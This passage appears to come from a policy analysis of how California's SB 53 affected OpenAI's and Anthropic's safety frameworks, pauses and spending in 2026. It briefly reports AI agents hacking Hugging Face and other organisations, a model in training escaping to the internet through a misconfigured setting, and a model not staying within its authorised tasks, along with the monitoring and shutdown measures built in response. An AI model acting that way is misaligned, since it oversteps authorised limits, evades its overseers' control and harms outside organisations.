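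The complaint's opening page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The state wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. It pointed to the technical reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July.

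If the state wins, a developer could face large costs for a safety promise in a blog post as well as in its framework. Moving an ambitious promise to a voluntary document would then protect the developer less.

The lawsuit could also discourage openness. The Attorney General used OpenAI's own reports as evidence, including one finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A developer's lawyers might conclude that publishing such findings is dangerous. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the state also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Two days after the suit, however, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a new account of how it contains and monitors its models.

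### How the frameworks changed

Anthropic made the best-known retreat from a safety promise less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. It had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped the pledge in a new version, in force from 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

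The timing fits the theory that developers promise less when their promises become enforceable, but the details fit less well. Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to satisfy SB 53, and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The law's duty to comply therefore probably did not apply to the pledge, although its ban on misleading statements did. Anthropic may still have worried that a court would treat the two documents as one.

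Competition is a simpler explanation, and it is the one stated in the policy. A company that pauses alone may lose customers and staff to less careful rivals without making the industry any safer. OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, five months before California enacted SB 53. Its revised framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The bill was already before the legislature, so OpenAI might have anticipated the law, but competition gave both companies sufficient reason to make the change.

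Anthropic's new policy relies more on published goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal set in February to build an internal method of getting past the company's own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to match everything that hundreds of outside participants had found in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays people to report ways around the safeguards. Anthropic gave itself until January 2027 and said it had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. It declared the goal complete in October.

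A goal with a stated level of confidence is much safer to publish than a promise, because a company can miss it without having misled anyone. Companies may therefore set more ambitious goals this way than they would as enforceable promises. But Anthropic judged its own success here, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it finished early because it worked hard or because the goal was easy.

OpenAI also began rewriting its framework in August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack and a new model, Astra, coming close to its critical threshold for cyber risk. The new monitoring adds about 20 percent to OpenAI's computing costs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), which is more than a company would need to spend if it only wanted a promise it could keep cheaply.

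### Pauses and an accord

Developers paused work more often, even as some of their written promises became weaker. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. In August, it announced that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

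OpenAI had another accident on 20 September, when a model in training exploited a misconfigured network setting to reach the internet. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the November account. It has since built a system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Later that month, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks.

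Some of these pauses may not have been voluntary. A pause is compulsory if a developer's framework calls for it and SB 53 makes the developer follow that framework. OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development for models at its critical level, so some of the company's work on Astra may have been legally required. Outsiders can't tell without seeing the company's internal decisions.

The White House accord of 29 September calls for its signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) to adopt internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. President Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

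The accord had some effect on what OpenAI did, or at least on how OpenAI explained it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November the company agreed to give four outside groups access to its unreleased models and internal systems. One of them, METR, will examine the alignment and monitoring of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI said the agreements supported its commitments under the accord. But it had also just been through several accidents and a lawsuit, so it might have invited the evaluators without the accord.

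The longest delay came on 30 November, when Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, in addition to dozens who had already moved. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no accident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he could extend the delay if progress on safety falls short by January.

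Some news reports described the step differently. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, called it a pause in the general release of new models. The difference affects estimates of how much Anthropic sacrificed, because leaving a finished model unused costs a company more than starting a training run late. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) points out that Anthropic also continued smaller research projects during the delay, so it will recover some of the time.

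Six weeks is still a long delay if Amodei is right that only a few months separate the leading American developers. A company with a three-month lead would lose almost half of it. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it in research to improve later models. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes this as an experiment to slow the process by which AI systems help build their successors.

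### Spending and kept promises

No frontier developer appears to publish a regular safety budget, so outsiders can't compare voluntary spending before and after SB 53. The available figures measure different things. Anthropic's estimate of a 6 percent safety share covers one week of research compute. OpenAI's 20 percent is the overhead added by monitoring. If that means 20 units of compute for every 100 units of monitored work, monitoring takes about 17 percent of the total for that work, but this doesn't measure OpenAI's spending on safety research.

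Staff numbers are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's transfers are large, but a network engineer who moves to a security project may do much the same job as before. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI said after the Hugging Face attack that it was "investing significantly more" in its ability to stop misbehaving models, but it gave no amount.

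Researchers know a little more about whether companies keep their promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the commitments they had made to the Biden administration in 2023. The average company earned a little over half the possible points, and OpenAI came first with 83 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights. The scores rely on what companies disclosed, so a company that kept a promise without disclosing it would appear to have broken it, and companies have the most reason to withhold information about security.

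OpenAI could score high despite breaking its promise of compute for its safety team because the scores covered a different set of commitments. Promises to publish something are easy to check and fairly easy to keep. When a competitor catches up, a developer is most likely to drop its promises to give up compute or time, which are much harder to keep.

### Which explanation fits

At least six explanations could account for what developers did in 2026, and they predict different patterns.

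| Explanation | Expected pattern | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Developers do only what the law requires | Less optional safety work after January 2026 | Several pauses and more safety staff |
| Enforceable promises become modest | Weaker or vaguer frameworks, mainly in binding documents | Anthropic dropped a pledge from a voluntary document |
| Competition | Promises that depend on competitors, and few costly delays | Both companies added such conditions but also accepted delays |
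| Accidents | Safety work soon after each accident | OpenAI's pauses fit; Anthropic denies it for November |
| More capable models | More safety work at each new level of capability | Fits, but accidents grew more serious too |
| Threat of further laws | Visible safety work near lawsuits and political debates | Fits the timing in November |

The record contradicts the simplest form of crowding out, in which developers stop at the legal minimum once a law takes effect. Anthropic's November delay came 11 months after SB 53 took effect and went well beyond what the law required. The law could still have reduced developers' motivation by a smaller amount. If accidents alone would have led a company to pause for ten weeks, but resentment of the law cut the pause to six, outsiders would see only that the company went from not pausing to pausing for six weeks.

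Competition alone cannot explain the pauses either, because it gives each company a reason to keep going. OpenAI says its September pause hurt its competitive position, according to the Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, though the company has an interest in saying so. Competition does help explain why developers weakened their promises to pause and then asked for common rules. In essays on 30 November, Amodei called for a law that would let regulators block dangerous training, and OpenAI's leaders argued that shared standards would keep cautious developers from falling behind. Both positions match the earlier argument that a law can make a mutual promise credible.

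Accidents are the best-supported explanation for OpenAI's actions. It stopped work soon after it discovered each one, and its new safeguards address the specific failures, such as the escape from a test environment. But the accidents also resulted from greater capability, since a weaker model could not have broken into Hugging Face. Separating the effects of accidents from those of capability would require comparing OpenAI with a developer whose models became equally capable without an accident. Anthropic is a poor candidate because its own models had broken into three organisations.

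The threat of further law is the hardest explanation to dismiss. OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for a stricter law, so they may have invested in safety to help shape it rather than to head it off. According to Terms.Law (2026), a lawyer's site summarising Politico's reporting, both companies spend money through lobbying and rival political groups to influence state AI laws without trying to stop them. A good safety record makes a company more persuasive in such negotiations. Anthropic had also first sold shares to the public on 19 November, so its announcement reached new investors as well as legislators.

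There is no suitable comparison group, because the leading American developers all came under SB 53 on the same day, and those below its thresholds have weaker models and less money. A better test of the theory of modest promises will come before January 2028, when auditors in Illinois start to check whether developers follow their frameworks. If the theory is right, developers should remove demanding commitments or make them vaguer in the months before the audits, especially in the documents that auditors will read. New York's law should have a smaller effect in January 2027, because it requires the same framework as California's and adds no auditor.
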